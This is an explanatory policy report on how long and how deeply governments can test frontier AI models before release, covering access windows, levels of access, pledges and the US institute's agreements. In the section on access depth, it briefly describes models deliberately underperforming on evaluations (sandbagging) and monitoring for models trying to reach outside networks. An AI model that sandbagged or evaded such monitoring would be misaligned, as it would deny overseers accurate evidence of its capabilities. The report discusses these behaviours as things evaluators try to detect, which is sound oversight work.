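# Rules and Agreements on How Long and How Deeply Governments Can Test AI Models Before Release

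## What does pre-deployment access to a model consist of?

Pre-deployment access lets an outside tester, or external evaluator, use an AI model before its developer releases it. The evaluator may work for a government or a private organisation, and tests whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon, break into computer networks or do other serious damage. The models tested are frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their day. Developers mostly keep these models on their own servers, so an evaluator can use only what the developer provides.

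The US institute, a small centre at the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), does the US government's unclassified testing. It has had three names. The Biden administration set it up as the US AI Safety Institute after a 2023 executive order. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (NIST, 2025). By late October 2026 it was called CAISSI, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Its current full name is the title of its NIST web page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story.

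That counterpart is the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which has been building its testing team since November 2023. It was called the AI Safety Institute until 14 February 2025, according to a note on its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*. The European Union has the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission. Unlike the two institutes, the AI Office is a regulator and supervises the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models.

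### The path from training to release

Training a large model takes weeks or months, and the developer saves copies, called checkpoints, along the way. Early checkpoints may lack the later training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, and two checkpoints from the same month can behave differently. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) note in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a paper for the British defence think tank RUSI, that pre-deployment tests typically run on development checkpoints. The evaluator therefore usually tests an unfinished version of the model.

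The company's own staff then start to use the model. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that this stage lasted roughly six months for OpenAI's GPT-4, and think it has since become shorter. Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, on 24 February 2026. Anthropic announced the model six weeks later, on 7 April, and gave it only to selected cybersecurity partners, with no plan for general release.

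Public release can also come in stages. The Chinese company Moonshot opened its Kimi K3 model to users over the internet on 16 July 2026 and published its weights (the numbers that make up the model) eleven days later, according to *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026). The later date matters more for some risks, because a company can shut down a hosted service but can't recall weights that others have downloaded.

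"Before release" can therefore mean before any of several events, and the wording in use does vary:

- Before broad internal use. xAI told the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, that outside tests of its Grok 4 model had finished by then. The answer appears in Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), and xAI did not name the testers.
- Before release to chosen partners. This is the event in Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).
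- Before public release. The US institute's 2024 agreements use this event, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research, Testing*.
- Before the developer places the model on the EU market. The law firm BCLP describes a duty of this kind under the EU's Code of Practice, though what the developer owes by that date is a report to the AI Office.

Mythos Preview shows why it matters which release an agreement refers to. If Anthropic had given a government access a month after its partners, it would have kept a promise of access "before public release" but broken a promise of access "before release to partners".

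The term "deployment" is also unclear. Stix and colleagues, in *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), found that in most of the definitions they examined, "deploy" could cover more than public release, and that some explicitly included internal use. A duty that applied to internal use would catch risks earlier, but outsiders would struggle to check compliance. Kwon and Casper point out in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) that governments generally can't see when a company starts using a model internally.

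### How long: the parts of a window

The access window runs from the evaluator's first use of the model to its release, or to whatever else ends the pre-release test. Published figures often measure something slightly different. For the test of GPT-5 by METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do on their own, miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* gives three dates in 2025: a first checkpoint on 10 July, preliminary results on 1 August and release on 7 August. (miclchen compiled the list with an AI model and only spot-checked it, so the dates are provisional.) The first checkpoint came 22 days before the preliminary results and 28 days before release. METR itself wrote of three weeks. Comparing two models by "weeks of access" therefore requires knowing which period each figure covers.

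The developer and the evaluator may also disagree about when access starts. The developer might count from the day it sends login details, while the evaluator counts from the day the system works. If the connection fails for the first two days of a five-day test, the evaluator loses 40% of its testing time.

If a developer delivers a new checkpoint during the testing period, a rule could either restart the period or let it continue. On the same list, Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, received one checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and another on 26 January, ten days before the release on 5 February. A restart would hardly matter in this case, but it would matter a great deal if the final version arrived in the last week of a month-long testing period. Without a restart, a developer can use up most of the period on an early draft. But if every change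 restarts the period, each safety fix delays the launch, which gives the developer a reason to stop fixing things or to keep testers out until the model is nearly finished. A rule could restart the period only for substantial changes, but someone would have to decide which changes are substantial.

A longer window doesn't remove this problem and may make it worse. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* warns that a model may change so much over 20 business days that the tested version no longer resembles the released one (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026).

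Finally, the testing window usually ends at release, but it can end sooner. According to miclchen's list, METR finished its work on OpenAI's o1-preview on 9 September 2024, three days before launch. Such a gap is useful if the company reads the results and could still change its mind. Testing can also continue after release, as the US agreements of 2024 provide, although by then the findings can't prevent the launch.

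The most important distinction is between a minimum window and a maximum one. Compare two terms with the same number in them:

- "At least 30 days before release": a developer that gives five days has broken the term.
- "Up to 30 days before release": a developer that gives five days has kept it.

The 30 days in the executive order are a maximum, which protects the developer from an open-ended delay but doesn't guarantee the evaluator any time. The EU Code's "at least 20 business days" (four weeks) is worded as a minimum, but the wording alone doesn't determine whether a developer must comply.

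### How deep: the ladder of access

Depth of access refers to what the evaluator may use. The shallowest level is black-box access, in which the evaluator sends prompts through an interface and reads the model's answers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) reports that most current third-party evaluations work this way. Black-box access can reveal plenty of dangerous behaviour, but a refusal gives the evaluator little evidence of whether the model is unable to do the task or is able but has learned to decline.

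The next deeper level of access is to a version with reduced safeguards. The developer supplies a copy without the training that produces refusals (a "helpful-only" version) or switches off the filters that block dangerous prompts and answers. The evaluator can then measure what the model can do, which is roughly what a criminal would have after defeating the safeguards. Developers "frequently" give the US institute such versions, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, published in May 2026. Some developers already make them for their own purposes, so they can hardly object to sharing them because of the cost of building them. Delaney and colleagues note, for example, that Anthropic used a helpful-only Mythos Preview in a virology trial.

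The next level of access is the reasoning text, the intermediate steps that many current models write before they answer. It helps an evaluator distinguish real inability from a refusal or from deliberate underperformance, known as sandbagging. METR warned that its preliminary test of OpenAI's o3 was "not robust to sandbagging", and the Future of Life Institute (2026) concluded that METR could not have detected sandbagging without seeing the model's internal reasoning. That conclusion is slightly too strong, since reasoning text may not reflect what produced the answer, but reading it still gives an evaluator more evidence. It also matters whether the developer provides the raw text or a summary.

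The next level of access covers the model's internals. These include the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next word or word fragment, the activations (the numbers inside the network as it works), and the gradients, which show how a change to the network would change its output. The probabilities help evaluators measure rare behavior. If a model produces one particular dangerous answer once in every 10,000 attempts, an evaluator who collects 1,000 answers has about a 90% chance of never seeing it (0.9999^1,000 ≈ 0.90). With the probabilities, the evaluator can calculate the chance of that exact answer directly, though only if they thought to check for it. Charnock and colleagues put fine-tuning (further training on the evaluator's own data) at about the same depth of access, because it can bring out abilities that ordinary prompts miss. They also acknowledge a risk to the developer,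 since outsiders can use the probabilities to work out a model's size and parts of its design.

The deepest level of access is to the weights themselves. Someone with a copy can run any test, but can also strip out the safeguards or leak the model, so developers guard the weights closely. Evaluators can test the model's internals without taking a copy if they work on the developer's servers or at its premises. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues found, based on public information, that no external evaluator had yet tried full access of this kind on a closed model.

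The usual terms, black-box, grey-box and white-box access, are too loose to specify what an agreement provides. Charnock and colleagues put reasoning text in their lowest access level, while Hurel and colleagues adopt the same three levels but put raw reasoning text in the middle one. Readers of the two papers would therefore interpret "level 1 access" differently, so it is safer for an agreement to list each item that testers will have access to.

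### What limits each rung

An evaluator with the right version of a model may still be unable to test it properly, most obviously because of rate limits, which cap usage such as requests per minute or tokens (word fragments) per day. xAI told the Future of Life Institute that it had given outsiders a helpful-only model or one without filters, for more than five weeks at the longest, but with rate limits. These limits were higher than those for its customers, but whether they were high enough depends on the test, since a long hacking task uses far more tokens than quiz questions do.

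Computing power and tools matter for the same reason. A model often does better with more time to think, or with software that lets it run code and retry after a mistake. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the EU Code gives both as examples of what evaluators should adjust to avoid underestimating a model. If testers have a weaker set-up than customers will have, a reassuring result may be due only to that weaker set-up.

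Pre-deployment access can include documentation, which Charnock and colleagues divide into four kinds: what went into the training data, how the developer will configure the model for users, what the developer's own tests found, and which safeguards it has added. Without documentation of the safeguards, for instance, an evaluator may spend days attacking a filter that the released product won't have.

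Time and depth also affect each other. An evaluator with three days can make little use of a thousand pages of internal test reports. Access to probabilities can make up for some lost time, because the evaluator needs fewer samples for the same precision, but it doesn't help with designing a new test.

### Instruments, in order of force

Governments obtain access under several kinds of instrument. From strongest to weakest in law, they run as follows.

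| Instrument | Whom it binds | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Every developer within its scope, willing or not | EU AI Act; California's SB 53; New York's RAISE Act |
| Code tied to a statute | Developers that sign it; the rest must show in another way that they comply with the statute | EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice |
| Contract | The parties, who can go to court or end the deal | A US government purchase of AI services |
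| Memorandum of understanding | The parties, as a statement of what they intend; courts usually can't enforce it | The US institute's 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic |
| Public pledge | Nobody in law; a company that breaks it risks its reputation | The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, made at the Seoul summit in 2024 |

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the EU Code as a voluntary tool to help companies comply with binding rules, so a company may decline to sign it but must still comply with the EU AI Act. Contracts have had less attention as a route to testing. FedScoop's *GSA, NIST team up to evaluate AI before agency deployments* reported in March 2026 on a draft clause for federal AI purchases that included rights for government evaluations. Such a clause would bind only companies that want to sell to the government, and it may apply only to products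 already on sale.

Executive Order 14409 doesn't fit neatly into the table because it directs federal agencies to design a framework that developers can choose whether to join.

Legal force is also a separate matter from content. A statute can bind every large developer and give no tester any access at all, while an unenforceable memorandum can lead to weeks of work on a model without safeguards. For any instrument, then, four questions need an answer from the text itself:

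- Who owes access, and to whom? A duty to commission outside tests is different from a duty to let a government in.
- For how long? The answer should include what starts and ends the window, and whether the number is a minimum or a maximum.
- To which version of the model, and at what depth? If the text names no version, the developer can choose the checkpoint.
- What follows if the developer refuses? It could be a fine, a ban on sale, the loss of a contract, bad publicity or nothing.

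## What have companies pledged in public?

Companies that build frontier models have made four main public pledges on outside testing since 2023. None of the pledges guarantees government testers a minimum period of access or access to a particular checkpoint, and none carries a legal penalty for breaking it. They differ mainly in who does the testing and when.

| Pledge | Who does the outside testing | When |
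|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, July 2023 | Experts whom the company chooses | For each major public release, with no date |
| Bletchley statement, November 2023 | Governments see to it that someone does | Before and after deployment |
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | Outside evaluators or the company's home government, "as appropriate" | The company assesses risks before deployment, but outside tests have no date |
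| White House Accord, September 2026 | An auditor or evaluator that the company hires | No date relative to release |

### The White House commitments of 2023

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made the first pledge on 21 July 2023, according to the American National Standards Institute's notice *Leading AI Companies Sign U.S. Government Commitment on Safety, Security, and Trust* (2023). Eight more companies joined later that year. Apple became the sixteenth in July 2024, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024).

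In the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (July 2023), the companies promise "internal and external red-teaming of models or systems", which means deliberately attacking a system to find out how it fails. For major public releases, they also promise to draw on "independent domain experts". These could include government scientists, but the company decides whom to invite. Governments are mentioned mainly in a separate promise to "work toward information sharing", which a company can keep by telling officials what its own tests found, without letting them use the model.

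The text sets no minimum length for the outside tests, so one afternoon of testing by an outside expert would satisfy it. It is also unclear whether the tests must happen before release. According to the introduction, companies have a duty to make products safe "before introducing them to the public", which includes external testing. That sounds like a promise to test before release, but it isn't in the numbered list of commitments, and a company could argue that it agreed only to the list.

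The pledge could limit how deeply evaluators can test a model. It mentions access to unreleased weights only as a security risk, and the companies promise to limit that access to people "whose job function requires it". A company could still let an evaluator work with the weights on its own servers, but it could also cite this promise as a reason to refuse.

The July text covers only models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", and gives GPT-4, Claude 2 and a few others as examples of that frontier. If the frontier is fixed at July 2023, nearly every large model since then is in scope. If it moves with each release, only a model that beats all its rivals is in scope. The September version, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), instead compares a new model with the most advanced one the same company has made. Suppose a company's best model scores 60 on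 some measure of general ability and its rival's best scores 90. If the company then releases a model that scores 80, it has promised to red-team it under the September text, but not under the July text if the frontier moves.

The companies meant the commitments to last until regulations "covering substantially the same issues" came into force. Nobody has the job of deciding when that has happened. The EU's AI Act and state laws such as California's SB 53 cover some of the same issues, so a company could now argue that at least part of its pledge has lapsed.

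Later accounts sometimes overstate these commitments. The July 2023 text contains no promise to share details with the Commerce Department's testing division, which didn't exist yet, but Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) quotes a phrase from the text and describes the companies as having agreed to do so. The US institute got access through separate agreements, which it began signing in 2024.

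### Bletchley and the dispute over UK access

The UK government published *Safety Testing* (2023), a statement on testing, at the end of the AI Safety Summit it held at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The statement is a pledge only in a loose sense, because the UK wrote it as chair to record what the participants had agreed, and no company signed it. The participants included leaders from Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI.

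The Bletchley statement has the clearest wording of the four on timing. Tests for dangerous capabilities "should be conducted before and after those models are deployed". However, the statement treats this as a matter for governments, which "recognise their increasing role for seeing that external evaluations are undertaken". Developers accept a responsibility to "devise and conduct safety testing" of their own. The statement does not oblige them to let an outsider use an unreleased model, and it does not mention the length of testing, checkpoints or depth. Its last paragraph offers only a "shared ambition" to put the results into practice.

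The statement also gives each government a role for models "developed within their countries". This was awkward for the UK, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta are American companies. For governments of countries where companies deploy the models, the statement only preserves their existing responsibilities and powers. It does not require American developers to let the UK test their models before release.

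In a press release, the UK government described the outcome more strongly, saying that governments had "a role in seeing that external safety testing of frontier AI models occurs", without limiting this to models from their own countries. A reader would have expected the new UK institute to test the next American models routinely.

According to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*, Politico reported in late April 2024 that three of four major developers had yet to give the UK institute the pre-release access they had agreed to at Bletchley. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Politico that pre-deployment testing was a nice idea but very difficult to implement. When Computer Weekly asked the UK's technology department whether voluntary commitments were enough given these problems, it replied that the agreements reached that day in Seoul "speak for themselves".

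The companies have the better case on the published wording. They could point out that they signed nothing, and that the statement describes what governments should arrange and contains no promise of access from developers. The UK's case rests on the circumstances, since the companies attended a session about testing before deployment, and the UK announced in the same statement that its institute would be ready "in time to assess the next generation of models". A company that took part and then released a model without showing it to the institute arguably acted against the purpose of the meeting. Some companies may also have made firmer promises in person, but ministers had no published text to hold them to, which is a good reason to get such promises in writing. The UK has since signed memoranda with some developers.

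### Seoul and the dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

Companies agreed by name to the Seoul commitments, which they had not done with the Bletchley statement. The Seoul commitments are also longer. The UK and South Korean governments announced them with sixteen organisations on 21 May 2024, and more had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Signatories promised to publish a safety framework and to assess a model's risks before deploying it.

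The companies made only weak promises on outside testing in the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024, copy in the AGORA policy database). In assessing risk, they should "consider results from internal and external evaluations as appropriate", including evaluations by independent testers and by "their home governments", but the text doesn't require them to help produce any results. They also promise to explain "how, if at all" governments and other outsiders take part in the assessment, so a company could keep this promise by stating that it doesn't involve governments.

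The signatories affirm that external red-teaming is current best practice. This carries over the 2023 commitment and, like it, sets no minimum period or depth for the testing. The signatories also allow themselves to change their approach later if they publish their reasons.

One promise goes further than anything in the other pledges. A company must not develop or deploy a model at all if it can't keep the risks below a set threshold. In principle, a bad enough test result would stop the release. But the company sets the threshold, with input from governments only "as appropriate", and judges whether the model has crossed it. A developer that refuses every outside test can still keep the promise if its own staff conclude that the model is safe enough.

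The definition of "home government" matters particularly for the UK, because it means the government of the country where an organisation has its headquarters, and none of the original sixteen had its headquarters in the UK. The text also mentions "other bodies their governments deem appropriate", so the US government could name the UK institute as a suitable tester of American models, but the UK government could not.

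In August 2025, 60 UK parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments over its Gemini 2.5 Pro model. In an open letter organised by the campaign group PauseAI, they complained that Google had released the model in March 2025 without publishing a safety report alongside it, and had not made clear what part government testers had played. Google told Time magazine that it was keeping its public commitments, and that its models, including Gemini 2.5, went through checks by the UK institute and other outside testers. That reply is consistent with checks either before or after launch.

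The letter complains about both access and openness, and the access complaint is the weaker. Even if the UK institute received Gemini 2.5 Pro only after its release, Google could answer that it never promised earlier access. Its home government is the American one, and the Seoul text calls for even that government's involvement only where "appropriate". The parliamentarians could reply that Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, has its headquarters in London, although the organisation on the Seoul list is Google.

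Google's critics have a better case on openness. Google had promised to explain how outsiders were involved and to report publicly on its models' capabilities and limits. Letting the public use a model without publishing such a report seems to violate the purpose of those promises. Google could reply that neither promise has a deadline. It had also told the news site TechCrunch in the spring that it hadn't published a report because it considered the March release "experimental". The Seoul text doesn't define deployment, so Google could argue that an experimental release doesn't count, while its critics could argue that a model is deployed once the public is using it. A sentence requiring the report by the day the public first uses a model would have settled this part of the argument.

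### The White House Accord of September 2026

The most recent of the four pledges is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump signed on 29 September 2026 with executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. ("Super intelligence" is the term Trump now prefers to "artificial intelligence".) *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The document is two pages long, one of them for signatures, and creates no new regulatory requirements, as Infosecurity Magazine reported. Trump called it morally binding.

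Each company agrees to set up four layers of control:

- Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and behaviour during training and deployment, including whether it breaks into computer systems.
- An internal team that checks whether those controls work.
- An "independent external auditor or evaluator", in the words that Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes from the document.
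- An independent committee of the board of directors, which receives reports from the others and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

The external auditor assesses whether the company's "controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended", which is different from testing a model. Suppose a company has software that should raise an alarm when a model tries to reach an outside network. An auditor can check from logs and records that the alarm works, perhaps without prompting the model. A government tester would want to know whether the model could break into the network, and would need the model itself, preferably a version with reduced safeguards. An auditor could do both kinds of work, since the Accord also allows for an "evaluator", but a company that offers only its logs could claim to have met its pledge.

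None of the four layers includes government testers. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord also doesn't set up a government-appointed auditor or a common testing method. It leaves the companies to agree on standards among themselves. The US institute's agreements with developers are separate. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology non-profit, told the Associated Press that the mission of government evaluators becomes unclear if companies are also being encouraged to hire their own. His point seems right but incomplete, because government testers would still have classified knowledge of weapons and hacking that most private auditors lack.

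The Accord is weaker than Bletchley on this point, because the Bletchley participants at least agreed that governments should make sure models are tested before deployment. The Accord does cover risks that arise during training, before any release. The July 2023 commitments leave out the training stage, and the Seoul commitments include it only "as appropriate". Under the Accord, however, the companies do the monitoring during training themselves.

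In November the Associated Press reported that the administration hadn't said how it would monitor the companies' compliance. On 3 December officials met representatives of the signatories and agreed some dates, which the White House published in a statement. (The statement lists SpaceX, where Elon Musk had signed for xAI.) Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* gives these deadlines:

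- By 31 December 2026, the companies will form the internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting internal controls in place.
- By 31 January 2027, they will have minimum internal standards for those controls. Each company "will aim to" have its board committee meet by the same date to review its compliance.

Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes the news outlet Semafor's view that the meeting "adds heft" to a nonbinding agreement. This view has some merit, because if the companies name their auditors, anyone can check in January whether each company has one. Outsiders could not check the vaguer promises of 2023 this way.

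But these dates are for hiring people and holding meetings. The auditor has no deadline for a first assessment, and companies don't have to wait for one before releasing a model. A company could hire its auditor on 31 December, release a new model the next day and still be on schedule. The White House says the auditor's job is to "monitor model safety", which is broader than checking controls and might justify access to models. The Accord's text is narrower, though, and a company that wanted to keep its auditor away from an unreleased model would presumably rely on it. The company would then report on its compliance to its own board.

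### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In an essay published on 12 September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for third-party evaluators "embedded" in AI companies. He committed Anthropic to this without waiting for its rivals. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then promised that his company would match the commitment, according to the Indian news agency ANI.

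Embedding evaluators inside a company could give them better access than any of the four pledges above. They could follow a model from one checkpoint to the next, rather than wait for a version a few weeks before launch. They could also see how staff use the model internally, which governments generally can't. But the company controls the terms, so evaluators aren't guaranteed any amount of time or depth of access. The Associated Press reported in November that Anthropic and OpenAI can limit the evaluators' access and drop their evaluations.

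This control matters most when the evaluator finds something bad. If an embedded evaluator discovers a dangerous ability a week before launch and asks for another month, the company can refuse and choose a different evaluator for the next model. Concern for its reputation might make the company hesitate, but only if the public is likely to find out. The evaluator's right to publish may therefore matter as much as an extra week of access.

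The embedded-evaluator pledge also overlaps with the Accord, which Anthropic and OpenAI both signed seventeen days after Amodei's essay. Since the Accord accepts an "auditor or evaluator", either company could meet both promises by hiring one private firm, and neither promise requires it to give a government tester access to the model.

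## What do the US institute's agreements with developers provide?

The US institute gets its access to unreleased models through agreements with individual developers. It has announced five: with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024, and with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. NIST's announcements describe testing before public release, but neither mentions a number of days, checkpoints, or a penalty for a developer that gives less access than the institute asks for.

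The agreements themselves may be more specific than the public statements about them. But no text of any agreement has become public, either from the parties or through the Freedom of Information Act, the US law that lets anyone request federal records. Any claim about what the agreements provide therefore depends on the announcements and the companies' statements.

### The agreements of 2024 and 2026

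NIST announced on 29 August 2024 that OpenAI and Anthropic had each signed a memorandum of understanding with the institute. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, each memorandum sets up a "framework" for the institute to get access to "major new models" both "prior to and following their public release". A framework for access falls short of a promise to hand over every model, and the announcement doesn't define "major". A company that updates its main model every two months could decide that only one update a year counts, and the institute would have no published definition to hold it to.

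The companies' own descriptions were even looser. Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, quotes Anthropic's Jack Clark as saying the institute would test models "before widespread deployment". Under that wording, a company could sell a model to a few hundred businesses before the institute tested it.

The institute, by then called CAISI, announced the other three agreements on 5 May 2026. They "build on previously announced partnerships", which the institute had renegotiated to fit directives from the commerce secretary and the AI Action Plan, the Trump administration's policy plan of July 2025. Reporters disagreed about which partnerships these were. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, identified them as the 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI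 models* described them as earlier voluntary agreements with the three new companies. MeriTalk's reading fits better because the 2024 agreements are the ones NIST had announced.

The two announcements compare as follows.

| | August 2024 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | OpenAI, Anthropic | Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI |
| Legal form | Memorandum of understanding | "Agreements", with no form named |
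| Timing | Before and after public release | Before models are publicly available, and after deployment |
| Length of access | Not stated | Not stated |
| Version of the model | "Major new models" | Not stated, though developers "frequently" supply versions with reduced safeguards |
| Subject of the tests | Capabilities, safety risks and ways to reduce them | Capabilities and risks that bear on national security |
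| Who takes part | The institute, which works with the UK institute on feedback | The institute, with evaluators from other parts of government |

The renegotiation seems to have changed what the tests cover more than their timing. The word "safety" appears throughout the 2024 release but nowhere in the 2026 one, which instead mentions "the state of international AI competition". Testing a model for dangerous medical advice would fit the 2024 description but hardly the 2026 one. Microsoft, however, describes its own agreement more broadly. Its chief responsible AI officer, Natasha Crampton, said the work would help with "large-scale public safety risks" as well as national security, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin to review AI models from Google, Microsoft, xAI*.

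The May release also says that the institute drafted the agreements with "flexibility" so that it could respond quickly to advances in AI. This makes a fixed number of days for testing less likely, though it doesn't rule one out. Flexibility helps an evaluator who wants to add a new kind of test without renegotiating, but it also helps a developer that wants to deliver the model late.

### Meta and other developers

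Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reported in May that "all five major frontier labs" were giving the government early access, a count that excludes Meta. Seven weeks later, Stanciuc (2026), in *The US is pressing Meta to let it review its AI*, described Meta as the only major US developer that had not agreed to submit its models. The report drew on a New York Times story that said the administration had been pressing Meta by email. Meta did not publicly confirm the emails' contents.

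It isn't clear which arrangement Meta was being asked to join. Stanciuc describes the reviews by referring to Executive Order 14409, but cites rivals' May agreements with the institute to show that they had already signed on. A company could join either arrangement without the other.

Meta and the institute may have been close to a deal in June, judging by the quotation in the title of Hale (2026), *We hope to sign the agreement soon*, but no signing had been reported by December 2026. Meta has taken part in other talks with the government. The White House invited it and other companies to discuss voluntary cybersecurity tests in August, and it is a party to the White House Accord. Neither requires an agreement with the institute.

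NIST's two releases don't name any other developer, such as Amazon or Nvidia. The list of five could be out of date, because the government could sign an agreement without announcing it. An unannounced agreement is more likely because the White House had the May announcement taken down. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* reported in June that White House officials had told the institute to remove it while the administration completed the executive order. The announcement's text is still available in the copy that NIST sent to its mailing list.

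### Depth in practice

The May release says developers "frequently" give the institute models with reduced safeguards, which ordinary customers don't get. This is good evidence that the practice is common, but a developer that supplied only the normal version of its next model would not obviously breach any obligation. "Frequently" also implies that some developers have sometimes not supplied such models, and the release doesn't say which developers or why.

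A full test requires both a version of the model with fewer safeguards, to find out what it can do, and the version with the safeguards that the public will encounter. Crampton said that the institute's work with Microsoft would "assess safeguards", which an evaluator can't do on a model without them. If the developer finishes the safeguards only in the last few days before launch, the evaluator has only those days to test them, even if it had a month of early access to the version with fewer safeguards.

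The release also reports more than 40 completed evaluations, some of them on advanced models that were still unreleased. This figure includes assessments after deployment, and the institute doesn't need an agreement for all of those. For example, it has evaluated the Chinese model DeepSeek, as Nextgov/FCW noted. The institute may have tested anywhere from a handful to nearly 40 models before their release.

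### Classified testing and the TRAINS Taskforce

The 2026 agreements "support testing in classified environments", meaning secure government facilities and networks where cleared staff can handle secrets. Nextgov/FCW wrote that the models "will be tested" there, but under the official wording, the agreements only allow for such testing.

Classified testing lets evaluators ask a wider range of questions. For example, a government scientist testing whether a model can correct a mistake in a weapon design may have to enter secret details to pose the problem and check the answer against other secret information. The scientist can't do either over an ordinary connection to a company's servers.

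Testing in a secure room doesn't necessarily give an evaluator deeper access to the model, since they could still be limited to sending prompts and reading answers. Access could be deeper if the developer has to install a copy of the model on a government machine that isn't connected to the internet, because the weights would then be on government hardware. The release doesn't say whether any developer has done this. Setting up such a machine also takes time, which matters if a short access window has already begun.

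The institute convenes experts from different agencies in the TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security). According to NIST, evaluators from across government "may participate" in tests and regularly give feedback through the group. Developers can therefore deal with one office instead of receiving separate requests from several agencies, and the institute gains some of the expertise in nuclear physics and pathogens that its small staff lacks. But the release gives the other agencies no right to see a model and doesn't include the number of tests they have joined.

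### Legal force

Jackson called the 2024 memoranda "non-legally binding" and contrasted them with SB 1047, a Californian AI bill then awaiting the governor's decision that would have penalized violations. The governor vetoed it a month later. If OpenAI had launched its next model without showing it to the institute, the institute would have had good reason to complain but almost certainly no legal case.

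The form of the 2026 agreements is less certain, since NIST calls them only "agreements". NIST does specify the form in *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations*, which announces a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA) with a non-profit that builds software for secure computation between organisations. Congress created CRADAs so that federal laboratories could share staff, equipment and results with outside partners. A CRADA is closer to a contract than a memorandum is. NIST may have used CRADAs with the developers as well, but its release on the 2026 agreements gives no reason to assume so.

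Making the agreements more legally binding wouldn't solve the problem of how long testing lasts. A court could enforce a developer's promise of access before public release, but it couldn't add a month of testing that the parties had left out.

NIST doesn't say in its releases how either side can withdraw. Memoranda commonly let a party leave at any time or after a short notice period, and these probably do too. Companies still have reasons to stay, because they get expert testing they can't buy elsewhere and national agreements help them argue against state laws. Sam Altman welcomed the 2024 memorandum, writing that it was "important that this happens at the national level", which Jackson read as indirect criticism of SB 1047.

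Anthropic's case suggests that the arrangement can survive a serious dispute. In March 2026 the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk after it refused to loosen its limits on the use of its models in autonomous weapons. Tom's Hardware reported in May that Anthropic's agreement with the institute had continued in a renegotiated form, while two lawsuits between the company and the government were still open. This is only one case, however, and neither side was obliged to continue the agreement.

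The institute has no power over a launch, whatever its test results. It can suggest changes, and the May release refers to "driving voluntary product improvements". Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reported in July 2026 that nobody in the federal government or at the developers is legally required to listen to the institute. For example, the institute was only peripherally involved when the government imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, although the institute seems to have tested at least one of them days earlier.

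### Control over publication

The releases don't specify whether the institute may publish its findings on an unreleased model, or whether the developer can see the report first or demand cuts. Both sides have good reasons to keep some test results confidential, because the results can contain trade secrets or instructions that would help an attacker. A Freedom of Information Act request wouldn't necessarily make the findings public, because the act lets agencies withhold trade secrets and confidential commercial information.

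In June 2026, White House officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, told the institute to stop publishing its assessments while the administration put the new executive order into effect, according to Hindustan Times. Some developers supported the institute, and OpenAI and other companies talked to officials about preserving the institute's power. In August, members of Congress began to ask why the reports had stopped. The institute was still not publishing them in November, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026).

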